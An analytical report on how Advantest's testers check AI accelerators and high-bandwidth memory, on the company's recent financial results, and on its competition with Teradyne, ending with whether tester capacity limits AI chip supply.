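# Advantest and the testing of AI accelerators and high-bandwidth memory

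## How do Advantest's machines test an AI chip and its memory?

Advantest is a Japanese maker of automatic test equipment, the machines chip manufacturers use to test electrically whether a newly made chip works. It started in December 1954 as Takeda Riken Industries, a maker of electronic measuring instruments, and took its present name in October 1985. It bought the tester company Verigy in July 2011, according to Advantest's *Annual Securities Report and Business Report* (2026), and so acquired the V93000, which it now sells for testing AI processors. The company also makes memory testers, robots that load chips into testers, the hardware that connects chips to the testers, and systems that run finished chips in conditions close to real use.

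An AI accelerator is a chip designed for AI calculations, either a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a custom chip (ASIC) for one company's use. The name also covers the package of many chips that a data centre buys. In that package, one or more compute dies, each a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, sit beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a slab of fine wiring called an interposer joins them. Most of the testing sequence follows from the fact that a factory can't in practice replace a bad part once it has bonded them all together.

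### One test, step by step

A tester works inside a test cell, and its head holds electronic cards. Some of these, the pin electronics, put a high or low voltage on a chip's terminals at an exact moment and compare the voltage that comes back with the expected one. Other cards supply power, which for a large processor means hundreds of amps. If the chips are still part of a wafer, a machine called a prober lifts the wafer against a probe card, a board with thousands of fine contacts. If they are packaged, a machine called a handler takes each one from a tray and presses it into a socket. Engineers write a test program for each chip design to set the voltages, temperatures, signals and limits.

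The V93000 is a tester for logic chips, also called a system-on-chip (SoC) tester, and its owner can equip it with different cards. Advantest's *Q1 FY2026 (Three months ended June 30th, 2026) Financial Briefing Q&A Summary* (2026) estimates the company's 2025 share of the SoC tester market at 66%. It also describes the configurations for GPUs, CPUs and custom AI chips as often very similar. A chip company can therefore move its testers from one kind of processor to another.

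A typical program first checks that every contact touches and that the chip draws no current that would betray a short circuit. The bulk of the work is then scan testing. A processor holds millions of one-bit storage cells, and in test mode extra wiring links them into long chains. The tester shifts a string of ones and zeros into the chains, lets the chip run for a clock cycle or so, and shifts the result out. A bit that differs from the expected answer points to a fault: a wire stuck at one value, a break, a path that responds too slowly. Graening, Talukdar and colleagues (2025), in *CATCH*, an open-source cost model for packages of several dies, price such a test as

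cost = K × N × L × T

where K is the cost of a second on the machine, N the number of patterns, L the length of the chain and T the period of the test clock. Take 20,000 patterns, a chain of 5,000 cells and a clock period of 10 nanoseconds (my-own-round-number territory, but the scale is instructive) and the scan test lasts one second.

The test program often sorts chips into grades by speed and power instead of just passing or failing them. The tester can also blow tiny fuses on the chip to store settings or switch off a defective block, so a chip with one faulty core can be sold as a cheaper model. Detailed test results matter even more for dies that will share a package. *DT-MATCH* (2026), a paper on pairing dies, points out that one die may have several interfaces, each with its own defects and spare connections, so whether the die is usable depends on its partner.

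### An accelerator from wafer to server

The first test is wafer sort, in which a prober and an SoC tester check every compute die while it is still on the wafer, commonly once cold and once hot. It catches gross manufacturing faults such as shorts, breaks, stuck wires and dead blocks of on-chip memory. *Test Flow for Advanced Packages* (2017), a white paper from Amkor, which packages and tests chips for other companies (an OSAT), describes wafer sort as a check of function rather than performance. Heat is one reason for this limit. The wafer lies on a single large metal chuck, which historically had one temperature sensor in the middle, and a die that suddenly draws full power can overheat or burn the probes.

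A saw then cuts the wafer, which can crack a die or weaken its connections, so some manufacturers test dies again one at a time. *Singulated Die Test Ensures Stacked Die Quality As Power Density Rises*, a Semiconductor Engineering article based on Advantest's own work, describes a V93000 docked to the company's HA1200 handler, which holds a bare die and controls its temperature directly. Advantest sells both machines, so it has a commercial interest in recommending the step. Even so, according to the article, the method has existed since about 2015 with limited adoption, and customers must weigh the gain in yield against the capital cost.

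In CoWoS, the assembly process of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, machines then bond compute dies and memory stacks to the interposer through microbumps, solder joints a few hundredths of a millimetre apart, and afterwards bond the interposer to a package substrate. Optical and X-ray inspection can find a misplaced die or a misshapen bump, but only an electrical test can show that a joint conducts. Hurtarte (2025), in *Test Insertions and Test Challenges for AI-HPC in CoW[P]oS*, lists two test insertions (separate occasions for testing) between these bonding steps, one while the modules are still on the interposer wafer and one after the wafer is cut. Hurtarte works for Teradyne, Advantest's main rival, and co-chairs the test group of an IEEE roadmap for multi-die packages. These tests are meant to find broken joints before the module goes onto its substrate. They are hard to carry out because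 the tester can reach the module only through the larger bumps on its underside, and Teradyne (2026) calls today's wafer probes unsuitable for objects of this size.

A tester can reach a die that none of its contacts touch only if the designers build in a route. The IEEE 1838 standard defines test circuits that carry signals from a die at the bottom of a stack to those above it and return the responses, before, during and after bonding.

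Final test uses an SoC tester again, this time with a handler, a socket and often a liquid-cooled head. The package can now run at its working speed and power. The test detects damage from assembly, faulty links between processor and memory, and circuits that fail only when hot or heavily loaded. It also determines the chip's grade. Some makers add burn-in, which raises the voltage and temperature for a period so that weak parts fail before they ship.

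In system-level test, the chip runs real software on a board similar to the production one. Advantest sells separate systems for this. The test can catch faults that scan patterns miss, because scan patterns exercise circuits in isolation and some faults appear only when a workload makes the cores, memory and power supply interact. An IBM engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerators Usher In New Era For IC Test* describes running AI models on the finished accelerator card at voltages and temperatures away from their normal values, so that a chip with little margin fails during the test.

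Even so, many defective chips pass the factory tests. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) used data from Google's own fleet to estimate that about 5,000 processors per million have manufacturing defects that those tests missed, compared with an industry expectation of 100 to 500. The estimate covers a chip's whole life and was similar across types of compute chip. On one server platform, a few days of testing after installation found only 12% of the defective machines, and the other 88% were found in service. One reason is that factories consider more than several minutes of testing per chip impractical, while Google's system-level tests can last hours. Another is that the fault models behind scan patterns match real defects poorly. Because Google buys chips and has no testers to sell, this evidence is the best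 available check on vendors' claims of guaranteed quality.

### The memory stack

An HBM stack typically has up to 12 DRAM dies, now moving to 16, on top of a base die that communicates with the processor. Vertical wires through the silicon connect the layers. DRAM needs a different test machine from logic. A memory tester uses an algorithm to generate addresses and data, writes the data into the cells, reads it back and maps the failures, so the factory can then replace bad rows or columns with spare ones. Memory testers also work on many chips at a time, because each chip is cheap and takes a long time to test.

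Jin Yokoyama, Advantest's memory marketing head, told LaPedus in *Test Challenges Grow For DRAMs and HBM* that testing starts on the DRAM wafers with wafer-level burn-in, for which the company offers its B6700 system, followed by functional tests at low speed and at operating speed. The low-speed test runs the full set of memory algorithms to find bad cells. The operating-speed test exercises the die's interface to find dies that store data correctly but can't deliver it in time. Advantest's T5835 runs the operating-speed test, including on bare dies after cutting. The newer T5801 tests other fast memory types, including the GDDR7 used in graphics cards.

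Probing an HBM die through its microbumps would be slow and might damage them. The die has room for larger dummy pads, so manufacturers add these for the test instead. According to a 2022 presentation at NCCAVS, the northern Californian chapter of the American Vacuum Society, testing through these pads costs about a hundredth as much as probing single dies, because one touch of the probe card can cover a whole wafer.

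The base die is a logic chip and needs logic test patterns, much like a small processor. Leading-edge foundries make it in the newest generation, HBM4. Once the DRAM dies are in place, further tests stress the stack, check the vertical connections, repeat the hot and cold memory tests and measure speed. *Next Generation KGD Memory Test Achieved Wafer Level Speed Beyond 3GHz/6Gbps* (Ko and Liao, 2021) compared three places to test for speed and quality. Ko worked at the memory maker SK hynix and Liao at the probe-card maker FormFactor.

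| Where | Point of contact | Advantage | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRAM wafer, before stacking | Pads on the DRAM die | Earliest detection, ordinary probe cards | Blind to faults that stacking causes |
| Stacked wafer, before cutting | Sacrificial pads among the bumps | Tests the stack itself at moderate cost | Coverage depends on test circuits in the design |
| Single stack, after cutting | The HBM microbumps | Full coverage | Costly probe cards, delicate handling |

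Their example of testing complete stacks used an Advantest memory tester, the T5503HS2, on up to 64 stacks of the older HBM2 at once.

Once the memory stack is installed in an accelerator, probes can't reach the wires between it and the processor. According to Synopsys, a supplier of chip-design software, the HBM standard provides two other means of testing. Built-in circuits can test those wires and reroute a failed one, and a direct-access port lets the memory maker examine the cells. Thorough memory testing is still difficult at that stage, so the stack needs to work properly before it is installed.

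### The arithmetic of known good dies

A known good die is one that has been tested enough to justify putting it in a costly package. Suppose a package holds 2 compute dies and 8 memory stacks, each independently good with probability 0.99, and ignore assembly faults. The chance that all ten are good is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so about 96 of every 1,000 packages would contain a bad part. Raising the probability for each part to 0.999 would reduce that to about 10. About nine good parts are scrapped with each bad package, and HBM alone can make up more than half of a package's cost.

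The same rule applies inside the memory. For a stack of 12 DRAM dies and a base die to be good with probability 0.99, each of the 13 dies must be good with probability of about 0.9992, ignoring repair and stacking faults.

In the model of Graening and colleagues, if 60% of the dies on a wafer are good, a test has to catch 98.5% of the bad ones for 99% of the passing dies to be good. To raise that share to 99.9%, the test has to catch 99.85% of the bad dies. This takes many more test patterns, because the first patterns catch the easy faults and leave the rare ones. Google's figure of 5,000 escapes per million means that 99.5% of chips that have passed every test are good, but a die fresh from wafer sort has passed fewer tests.

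Packages made from good dies still need testing, because joints can fail during assembly. The model calculates assembly yield separately, by raising the success rate per joint to the power of the number of joints. With 100,000 joints and a one-in-ten-million chance of failure for each, 1% of packages would have a bad connection unless spare wiring could replace it.

### Why test content grows

Test content is the total testing a chip needs, counting both the number of insertions and the time each takes. Chips with more transistors need more scan data, and an accelerator has a great many transistors, mostly in thousands of copies of the same core. Packages with more dies have more joints to check and need checking on more occasions.

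HBM4 requires twice the test speed of its predecessor, HBM3E, according to *When AI Meets HBM*, an Electronic Design article by two Teradyne managers. At such speeds, every millimetre of metal in the probe card distorts the signal. The links between neighbouring dies pose a related problem because their weak transmitters can send a signal only a short distance. Hurtarte shows designs that place the test electronics 10 to 30 millimetres from the chip.

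Power also constrains testing. Accelerator packages draw from 300 to 2,000 watts, and Hurtarte expects test power to reach 5 kilowatts or more. Scan patterns can switch many cores at once, so engineers test the cores in groups to keep the die cool, which lengthens the test. For memory, power limits how many stacks a machine can test in parallel. A single HBM stack can draw tens of watts during test, and a machine that holds more than a hundred reaches its limit on electrical current. With fewer stacks per machine, the same output requires more machines.

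Newer chips can shorten testing by taking in test data through their fast PCIe ports and using better on-chip networks to deliver it to many cores at once. Most of the people who say test content is rising sell testers. But Mitra and colleagues also report that recent generations of processors undergo more manufacturing testing than older ones. They found no material improvement in the number of chips that corrupt data and still pass, which suggests that the pressure for more testing will continue.

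The growth is uneven across the test stages. In July 2026 Advantest told analysts that CPUs and accelerators need broadly similar wafer sort, with CPUs perhaps needing slightly more, but that accelerators need more intensive and longer final tests. It gave no test times in seconds. The comparison makes sense because an accelerator on the wafer is a large logic die like any other, and packaging adds the memory stacks, the joints and most of the heat.

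## How much has Advantest gained from AI, and how secure is its lead over Teradyne?

Advantest's sales more than doubled in two years, from ¥486.5 billion in FY2023 (the year to March 2024) to ¥779.7 billion in FY2024 and ¥1,128.6 billion in FY2025. Net income rose sixfold over the same period, to ¥375.4 billion, according to Advantest's annual filing. Starting from FY2023 makes the growth look a little stronger, because sales that year were 13% lower than in FY2022, but sales still doubled between FY2022 and FY2025.

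Advantest has continued to grow. Its *Consolidated Financial Results of FY2026 Q2 (Semi-Annual)* (2026) show sales of ¥845.2 billion and operating income of ¥456.8 billion for April to September 2026, up 60.5% and 96.5% from a year earlier. Sales in those six months were three quarters of full-year sales in FY2025.

Advantest has also raised its FY2026 sales forecast twice, from ¥1,420 billion in April to ¥1,714 billion in July and then ¥1,863 billion in October. Its recent forecasts have tended to be too low. According to *Advantest raises FY26 guidance after strong Q2 results* (2025), an Investing.com article that calls FY2025 "FY26", the company still expected sales of ¥950 billion for that year in October 2025. Actual sales were about ¥179 billion higher. The company had also expected a lull that winter while customers absorbed the machines they already had, but Advantest (2026) reported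 in January that the lull never came because customers brought orders forward. Although this was good news, those orders can no longer add to later demand.

### Volume, product mix and the yen

Some of the sales growth in the first half of FY2026 came from a weaker yen. Nearly all of Advantest's customers are abroad, and the dollar averaged 160 yen, up from 146 a year earlier. If Advantest had billed every sale in dollars, its dollar sales would have grown by 46%. On that assumption, the weaker yen accounts for about ¥74 billion of the ¥318.5 billion increase.

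The weaker yen had a proportionally smaller effect on profit. Advantest's *Earnings Forecast* (2026) estimates that each yen of depreciation against the dollar adds ¥5.8 billion to annual operating income, while each yen of depreciation against the euro subtracts ¥0.4 billion. By those estimates, the weaker yen added about ¥37 billion over half a year, a sixth of the actual rise in operating income.

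Advantest doesn't say how much of the rest came from selling more testers and how much from selling more profitable ones, but its margins give some idea. At the previous year's 44% operating margin, the first half's sales would have produced about ¥373 billion in operating profit. The higher margin, partly due to the yen, added the other ¥84 billion. Product mix probably explains much of the margin increase. In July to September 2025, SoC tester sales dipped while memory tester sales rose, and gross margin fell 2.9 points to 62.2%. In April to June 2026, when SoC tester sales grew strongly, it reached 69.5%, according to Advantest's *Q1 FY2026 (Three months ended June 30th, 2026)* (2026).

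The company didn't expect to keep that margin. The quarter had benefited from the reversal of earlier inventory write-downs, and testers contain a lot of DRAM, which the AI boom has made scarce and expensive. Net income is currently a poorer guide to the business because it included about ¥57 billion of financial income in the first half, mostly gains on investments.

Advantest's boom comes mainly from testing processors. SoC testers brought in ¥259.6 billion of its ¥367.5 billion in sales for April to June 2026, or 71%. Memory testers, including those for ordinary DRAM and flash as well as HBM, brought in ¥48.0 billion, or 13%. Handlers, interface hardware and services made up the rest.

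It is harder to tell how much of this comes strictly from AI. Advantest's *Q3 FY2025 (Three months ended December 31st, 2025) Financial Briefing Q&A Summary* (2026) puts "computing and communications" at about 80% of the 2025 SoC tester market and says that AI and high-performance computing made up most of that category, which also includes phone processors. If Advantest's sales follow the market's pattern, SoC testers for this category alone bring in more than half of its revenue.

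### From GPUs to custom chips and CPUs

Advantest (2025) told analysts in July 2025 that SoC tester sales were still "largely traditional GPU-based". In January 2026, GPUs remained the largest source of business, but the company expected extra production of custom AI chips to contribute the most to that year's market growth. These chips need about as much testing as GPUs, so demand for testers stays roughly the same when a cloud company orders them in place of GPUs.

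In July 2026 Advantest said the market for custom-chip testers could become as large as the market for GPU testers, or much larger. It attributed the latest increase in its market forecast to inference (running trained models), especially on CPUs. Demand for CPUs is growing partly because AI agents, which are becoming more common, use software that runs on them. A CPU needs less final testing than an accelerator, so this part of the growth depends on the number of CPUs.

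The shift makes Advantest less dependent on any one chip designer's success. Advantest sells to makers of both x86 and Arm processors and says that changes in their market shares hardly matter to it. But the shift also moves demand towards large cloud companies that design their own chips, and Teradyne already does business with some of them.

### NVIDIA as a customer

NVIDIA International, a subsidiary of the GPU designer, accounted for 20.2% of Advantest's sales in FY2025, up from less than 10% the year before. Its purchases rose from less than ¥78 billion to about ¥228 billion. That increase equals at least 43% of Advantest's sales growth for the year, although some of it may be purchases that NVIDIA's contractors used to make. TSMC accounted for another 11.1% of sales, and the five largest customers together accounted for about half.

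NVIDIA has no chip factories, so it probably places the testers it buys with the companies that package and test its chips. This is consistent with Advantest's shipping pattern, in which Taiwan is the largest destination because most of the SoC business from American designers without factories ends up there. The arrangement would reserve test capacity for NVIDIA's own products and let NVIDIA, rather than the contractor, choose the brand of tester. NVIDIA's preference therefore matters to Advantest beyond the 20.2%, because contractors may buy more machines to match.

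### Market size and shares

Advantest's market estimates have risen almost as quickly as its sales forecasts. The table gives them in billions of dollars, and the January figures come from Quartr's *Advantest (6857) Q3 2026 earnings summary*.

| Market | 2024 | 2025, estimated in October 2025 | 2026, forecast in January | 2026, forecast in July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SoC testers | 4.1 | 6.5–6.9 | 8.5–9.5 | 10.5–11.5 |
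| Memory testers | | 1.8–2.1 | 2.2–2.7 | 2.5–3.0 |

Teradyne's management said its estimate for 2026 agrees with Advantest's, according to Statementdog's *泰瑞達 (TER) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Teradyne's July results call. Both companies benefit from forecasting growth, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, their sales have risen so fast that the market has almost certainly grown too.

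Advantest estimates that its share of all testers rose from 58% in 2024 to 65% in 2025. It sees "a path" for its share of SoC testers to rise from 66% in 2025 to more than 70%, and it puts its share in high-performance computing even higher. Combined with the market sizes above, these figures imply a share of around 60% in memory testers.

The two companies' sales allow a rough check. *Teradyne Q2 FY 2026 Doubles Semiconductor Test Revenue on AI Compute* (Burke, 2026) breaks down Teradyne's revenue for April to June 2026 by type of tester. Advantest's yen figures are converted at that quarter's average rate of 159 yen to the dollar.

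| April–June 2026 | Advantest | Teradyne | Advantest's part of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SoC testers | $1.63 billion | $0.84 billion | 66% |
| Memory testers | $0.30 billion | $0.21 billion | 59% |
| Together | $1.93 billion | $1.06 billion | 65% |

This leaves out smaller makers, and including them would lower Advantest's share. On the other hand, Teradyne counts service as part of the SoC market, while Advantest reports it separately. With those reservations, 65% is believable.

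The recent trend is less encouraging for Advantest. Its *FY2025 (Period ended March 31, 2026) Financial Briefing Q&A Summary* (2026) describes continuing gains in market share. Yet between April–September 2025 and the same months of 2026, sales in its test-system segment grew by 47% in dollars while Teradyne's semiconductor test revenue doubled. Advantest's share of the combined total fell from 75% to 69%. These percentages are higher than those in the table because the segment includes handlers and other equipment. Teradyne's recovery looks stronger than it was because it started from a poor half-year, but the figures don't show Advantest gaining share on Teradyne.

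### Does Advantest dominate HBM testing?

Advantest, which investors often describe as the dominant supplier of HBM testers, warned in July 2026 that its share of the memory tester market might fall during the year, partly because it has never led in flash memory. It also said that faster memory had created test insertions it had "not fully captured". The company expects to regain share over the next few years with new products that it says customers have already committed to.

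Teradyne claims a "leadership position in HBM and DRAM". Its claim and Advantest's are easier to assess one production stage at a time.

Advantest has a broad range of products for testing DRAM at the wafer stage, but it competes there with South Korean companies such as YC and DI, which sell memory testers to Samsung and SK hynix.

The base die is a better opportunity for Teradyne because it is a logic chip, and Teradyne's Magnum memory testers can also run logic tests. A memory maker can therefore switch the same machine between base dies and memory. In July, Teradyne (2026) singled out base-die testing as a source of growth.

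Both companies also sell testers for finished HBM stacks. Teradyne launched the Magnum 7H for HBM and has benefited as memory makers add stack tests, though adoption was limited at first. According to StockStory's *5 revealing analyst questions from Teradyne's Q3 earnings call* (2025), Teradyne's chief executive, Greg Smith, said in late 2025 that only one major manufacturer had adopted the new HBM test steps.

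Neither company reports its share of each testing stage. Across all memory testers, Advantest outsold Teradyne by about three to two in April to June 2026. Teradyne's memory orders that quarter were more than twice its memory revenue, so its deliveries should keep growing. Advantest is probably still the larger supplier of memory testers, but calling it dominant in HBM testing would be an overstatement.

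### What Teradyne sells to AI customers

Teradyne's equivalent of the V93000 is the UltraFLEXplus. The company built its position on testers for phone, car and industrial chips, but testers for compute chips, which for Teradyne include CPUs, accelerators and networking chips, brought in 70% of its SoC tester revenue in April to June 2026. That was about $590 million, nearly seven times the figure of a year earlier. AI accounted for more than 60% of revenue across the whole company, which also makes robots and equipment for testing circuit boards.

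These orders come in waves. Teradyne's networking and cloud customers installed machines in the first half of 2026 and are now using them, and the company expects their next large purchases in the first half of 2027.

Teradyne's third-quarter results fit that description. *Teradyne (NASDAQ: TER) revenue jumps 70%* (Walen, 2026) reports total revenue of $1.31 billion, up from $769 million a year earlier, and semiconductor test revenue of $1.07 billion. But semiconductor test revenue was down from $1.12 billion the quarter before. Since memory and integrated systems test (system-level test of chips, and testing of disk drives) both set records, SoC tester revenue must have fallen, to below about $800 million. Advantest's sales rose 30% between the same two quarters. Teradyne expects fourth-quarter revenue of $1.25 billion to $1.35 billion, roughly flat from the third quarter.

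Testing custom chips is Teradyne's oldest business in AI. Teradyne calls companies that design chips for their own products "vertically integrated producers", and it valued the 2025 market for testing their chips at about $600 million, according to Statementdog's *泰瑞達 (TER) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. The compute market as a whole was worth about $5 billion. The GPU market, where Advantest is strongest, was therefore far larger than the custom chip market, and growth in custom chips should help Teradyne proportionally more than Advantest.

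Teradyne has now also entered GPU testing. In Teradyne's *TER Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Smith announced the first production orders for several systems to test a merchant GPU, one that its designer sells to other companies. Teradyne delivered the systems in the second quarter but hasn't named the customer. NVIDIA and AMD both sell such GPUs, so the orders don't establish that NVIDIA has taken on a second supplier.

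Advantest and Teradyne also compete in testing silicon photonics, which puts optical links on chips so that data can travel as light. This market is newer, and neither company has decades of installed machines to rely on. Advantest has a large order for testers for volume production and says it already leads. It expects the business to more than double in 2027 and then at least double again. Teradyne has bought a specialist, Quantifi Photonics, and sells its own system. Advantest considers it too early to say how big the market will be, so claims of leadership mean little yet.

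### What holds customers, and why they want a second supplier

Switching testers takes time and engineering work. Engineers have to rewrite the test program for the new machine's electronics and software, then run the same chips on the old and new machines until the results agree, a step called correlation. If the results differ, one machine might be passing bad chips or rejecting good ones that cost thousands of dollars each.

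The testers already installed in factories also discourage switching. Advantest calls the V93000 "a de facto standard" among foundries and OSATs. A chip designer that chooses it can find contractors with suitable machines and trained staff, while one that chooses another tester may have to supply the machines itself. SoC testers also last through several generations of chips. Advantest expects customers to keep buying new systems for at least two or three years and then to buy upgrades as well, most of which work only in Advantest machines.

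Because testers are durable, customers could test new designs on the machines they already have if chip production stopped growing. Advantest would then get few orders, even from customers who stayed loyal to its platform.

The companies agree that the main reason to take on a second supplier is security of supply. A chip designer that uses one brand of tester depends on one company's factories and parts, and has less room to bargain over price. Advantest's success has made this problem larger, because more of the world's AI chips now depend on its deliveries. In April, Advantest (2026) attributed its 2025 gains partly to having expanded production before demand arrived, which suggests that it could lose customers if it failed to deliver.

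In response to dual sourcing, Advantest says that it is "staying ahead" by assuring supply, and that customers choose testers mainly for technical ability. It says dual sourcing can also work in its favour, presumably where Teradyne is the established supplier. It plans to raise research and development spending by 46% in FY2026, to ¥114 billion.

Teradyne is trying to win orders from Advantest's customers through dual sourcing. Smith describes four steps, which take nine to twelve months if all goes well: a chance to compete, a working test solution, correlation and the start of production. By July 2026 Teradyne had completed correlation at a second hyperscaler, a company that runs very large cloud data centres. A customer's commitment to its existing testers therefore delays a switch by about a year, which is short compared with a tester's working life. The delay is a serious obstacle for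 a chip already in production, but much less of one for a chip still in design, which needs a new test program anyway.

In early 2026 Teradyne expected to win a single-digit share of GPU testing at first and thought its share could exceed 30% in the long run. If the customer is NVIDIA, and Teradyne had taken 30% of NVIDIA's direct purchases from Advantest in FY2025, Advantest would have lost about ¥68 billion, or 6% of its sales, in a year when sales grew by 45%. The loss would have been larger if contractors had shifted their purchases too. Still, a second supplier at NVIDIA would slow Advantest down without threatening its first place, as long as the market keeps growing.

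The two companies' longer-term hopes for market share are incompatible. If Statementdog's summary is right, Teradyne expects a percentage share of the whole tester market in the low 40s. SoC testers make up about 80% of that market. If Advantest reaches 70% of SoC tester sales, Teradyne would need to sell all the other SoC testers and about nine in every ten memory testers to get to 42% overall. The orders that Teradyne expects in the first half of 2027 should give an early indication of which company will fall short.

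## Does a shortage of testers limit the supply of AI chips?

A bottleneck is the step in production whose expansion would raise total output. If every chip has to pass through several steps, yearly output can't exceed the capacity of the smallest:

output = min(wafers, memory, packaging, testing)

Suppose foundries can make wafers for 12 million accelerators a year, memory makers can supply stacks for 9 million, packaging lines can assemble 10 million and testers can handle 11 million. The industry can ship only 9 million, which keeps its testers busy 82% of the time. Buying more testers wouldn't increase output, even if one company built nearly all of them. If a new design takes twice as long to test, the same testers can handle only 5.5 million chips a year, and testing becomes the bottleneck.

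Whether Advantest limits the supply of AI chips depends on how much testing the chips need and how many testers their makers can get. Its full order book and large market share don't establish that it does.

### How many testers do AI chips need?

For a single test insertion, the number is

testers needed = units per year × test seconds per unit ÷ (chips tested at once × usable seconds per year)

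Testing 10 million chips in a year would require about 480 testers if each tester handled one chip at a time and each test took 20 minutes. This assumes that maintenance, changeovers and repeat tests leave 80% of the year usable. If each test took 40 minutes, about 950 testers would be needed.

The number of testers needed rises with both the number of chips and the time each takes to test, so the two increases multiply. If packaging lines turn out 40% more chips and each chip takes 30% longer to test, the fleet of testers has to grow by 82%, from about 480 machines to about 870. A tester maker that only matched the growth in packaging would not meet demand.

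Test time can rise much faster than that. *What Does Advantest Do?* (Sean, 2026), an investor newsletter article, cites an estimate by the brokerage Nomura that NVIDIA's Rubin GPU needs about seven times as long in final test as its Hopper GPU, which went on sale in 2022. A Rubin also has far more computing power than a Hopper, so test time per unit of computing power has risen by less.

According to Advantest, chip companies may not know how long a test will take or how many insertions it will need until after tape-out, when they release the finished design to the factory, and characterization, when engineers measure the first chips across a range of voltages and temperatures. They need real chips to learn which faults are common, how many cores can switch at once without overheating, and which extra tests are worth their cost. By then the company may be only months from volume production.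 If the 20-minute test in the example takes 30 minutes instead, the company needs about 240 more testers at short notice.

We can't tell from this example whether the world has enough testers, because chip companies keep their test times secret. Advantest can now build 4,800 SoC testers a year, ten times the 480 in the example, but those machines also test CPUs, network chips and phone processors, and an accelerator's dies need wafer sort as well as final test.

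### How fast Advantest is expanding

The Edge Singapore reported in January 2026 that Advantest could build 3,000 SoC testers a year in July 2025 and aimed to reach at least 5,000 a year by March 2027. Advantest's chief executive, Douglas Lefever, called 5,000 the "bare minimum". The company has since brought its later targets forward more than once.

| Date | SoC tester capacity and targets, in systems per year |
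| --- | --- |
| July 2025 | 3,000 in place |
| January 2026 | 5,000 by March 2027, 7,500 "within a couple of years", then 10,000 |
| April 2026 | Ahead of plan for 5,000; 10,000 by the end of 2028 or, more likely, in 2029 |
| July 2026 | 10,000 earlier than planned; 15,000 or more under study |
| October 2026 | More than 5,000 in place; 10,000 "much sooner" than March 2029 |

Sean's October figures imply that Advantest reached its March 2027 target about five months early and raised capacity by at least two thirds in 15 months.

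Advantest also compares these figures with 2020, when it built about 1,000 systems. Today's testers each contain about twice as much equipment, so by its reckoning 10,000 of them would be a twentyfold increase. The number of chips tested would grow by less than that, because some of the added equipment supplies the extra power and signal channels that each chip now needs.

Sales confirm that output is rising quickly. SoC tester sales were ¥353.3 billion in July to September 2026, according to Sean, up 36% from the previous quarter. Memory tester sales grew only 11%, to ¥53.4 billion.

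### What slows the expansion

Money isn't the main obstacle to making more testers. In October, Advantest raised its forecast for FY2026 capital spending from ¥50 billion to ¥60 billion, about 3% of its forecast sales. It can spend so little partly because a contract manufacturer builds its SoC testers. That company is starting up a second factory in Southeast Asia, and Advantest's expansion depends on how well that start-up goes. Advantest makes more of its memory testers itself and says this makes their production harder to expand. That may be one reason why their sales grew more slowly than those of SoC testers, though weaker demand or lost market share could also explain the difference.

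Components are a more serious limit. In October 2026 Advantest said that demand for key parts, especially memory chips, still exceeded supply. Testers use DRAM to hold the patterns they send into chips, and memory makers are shifting wafers to AI products. Advantest expects the memory makers' new DRAM factories to start up only in late 2027 and 2028. Still, testers use a tiny part of the world's DRAM, and Advantest can probably secure enough by paying more. When it discussed its margins in July, it described memory mainly as a cost problem.

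Other parts are also in short supply. DIGITIMES Asia's *Chip test equipment makers hit by FPGA, CPU supply crunch*, citing the Korean outlet The Elec, reports severe shortages and sharply longer delivery times for several kinds of chip used in test equipment, including CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs (chips that a buyer can rewire electronically after purchase). A tester that lacks one of these parts can't ship, even if its maker has enough DRAM.

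Advantest's inventories rose from ¥231.7 billion to ¥352.4 billion between March and September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *アドバンテスト、通期予想を再び上方修正 売上高1兆8630億円に 中間期は過去最高* (2026), a Japanese news report on the half-year results. The total doesn't separate parts from unfinished testers, so the increase could be a sensible stockpile of scarce parts or could include half-built testers waiting for their last few parts.

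The last obstacle is the time it takes to add capacity. In April, Advantest said it has to decide on capacity a couple of years ahead because suppliers and factories need that long to prepare. Until recently, its customers gave it forecasts for about six months. Its closest customers and suppliers now work with it on an 18-month forecast, which Advantest attributes to the scale of the industry and the shortage of wafers and advanced packaging. That is still shorter than the planning period, so Advantest has to commit to capacity for demand that no customer has yet forecast. If AI investment slows, it could be left with far more capacity than it needs.

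### Have testers held back AI chips?

The best evidence of a bottleneck would be a growing backlog of assembled packages waiting to be tested at a chipmaker or OSAT, or lengthening delivery times for testers. Advantest's own statements are weaker evidence, because it has a reason to deny delays that might send customers to Teradyne. According to Morningstar's *6857*, an analyst's page on Advantest, the two companies control over 80% of the market, so customers have few other suppliers to choose from.

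Advantest has consistently denied that a shortage of testers limits the supply of AI chips. In October 2025 it told analysts that it had nearly tripled capacity in a few years, was building a buffer of spare capacity and had kept to its standard lead times, according to its *FY2025 Q2 (Three months ended September 30, 2025) Financial Briefing Q&A Summary* (2025). In July 2026 it said that it plans accelerator testing around the packaging capacity of foundries and OSATs, adds an allowance for longer tests, and expands again when demand begins to use up the buffer. It said it never wants to be "the critical path" for its customers.

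Yet in January 2026 Advantest attributed its better-than-expected results partly to expanding production early, which it called "a significant factor in resolving constraints". In the Japanese version of the answer, these are supply constraints. This admission deserves more weight than the assurances because it does not flatter the company. For at least part of late 2025, Advantest could have sold more testers if it had been able to build them.

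The same thing seems to have happened in 2026. Advantest raised its forecast in October because it could build and ship more machines than planned, according to Sean. Demand had probably used up its buffer, since a company with a comfortable buffer wouldn't sell more just because its factories could make more. 日本時事新聞 reports that customers also paid Advantest ¥44.2 billion more in advances during the half-year. Advances tend to rise with orders, but some buyers may have paid early to secure a place in the queue.

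Sean's conclusion that building testers is "the step that binds" is convincing for Advantest's own sales, but it doesn't follow that a shortage of testers limits the supply of AI chips. Chip companies order testers before they need them, so a late tester may use up some of their safety margin without delaying any chips. And if wafers or memory are scarcer than testers, an extra tester would stand idle.

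There is good evidence that other inputs to AI chips are scarcer than testers. LaPedus writes in *Foundryecosystem Report*, an independent newsletter on chip manufacturing, that most AI chip vendors can't meet demand because leading-edge foundry capacity is short. In January, Advantest said that the 2026 market for SoC testers would reach the upper end of its forecast range if there were enough wafers, advanced packaging and memory, so it expected the supply of chips to limit tester sales. Advantest benefits from blaming others, but it was also explaining to investors why its sales might disappoint, which gave it little reason to invent a limit outside its control.

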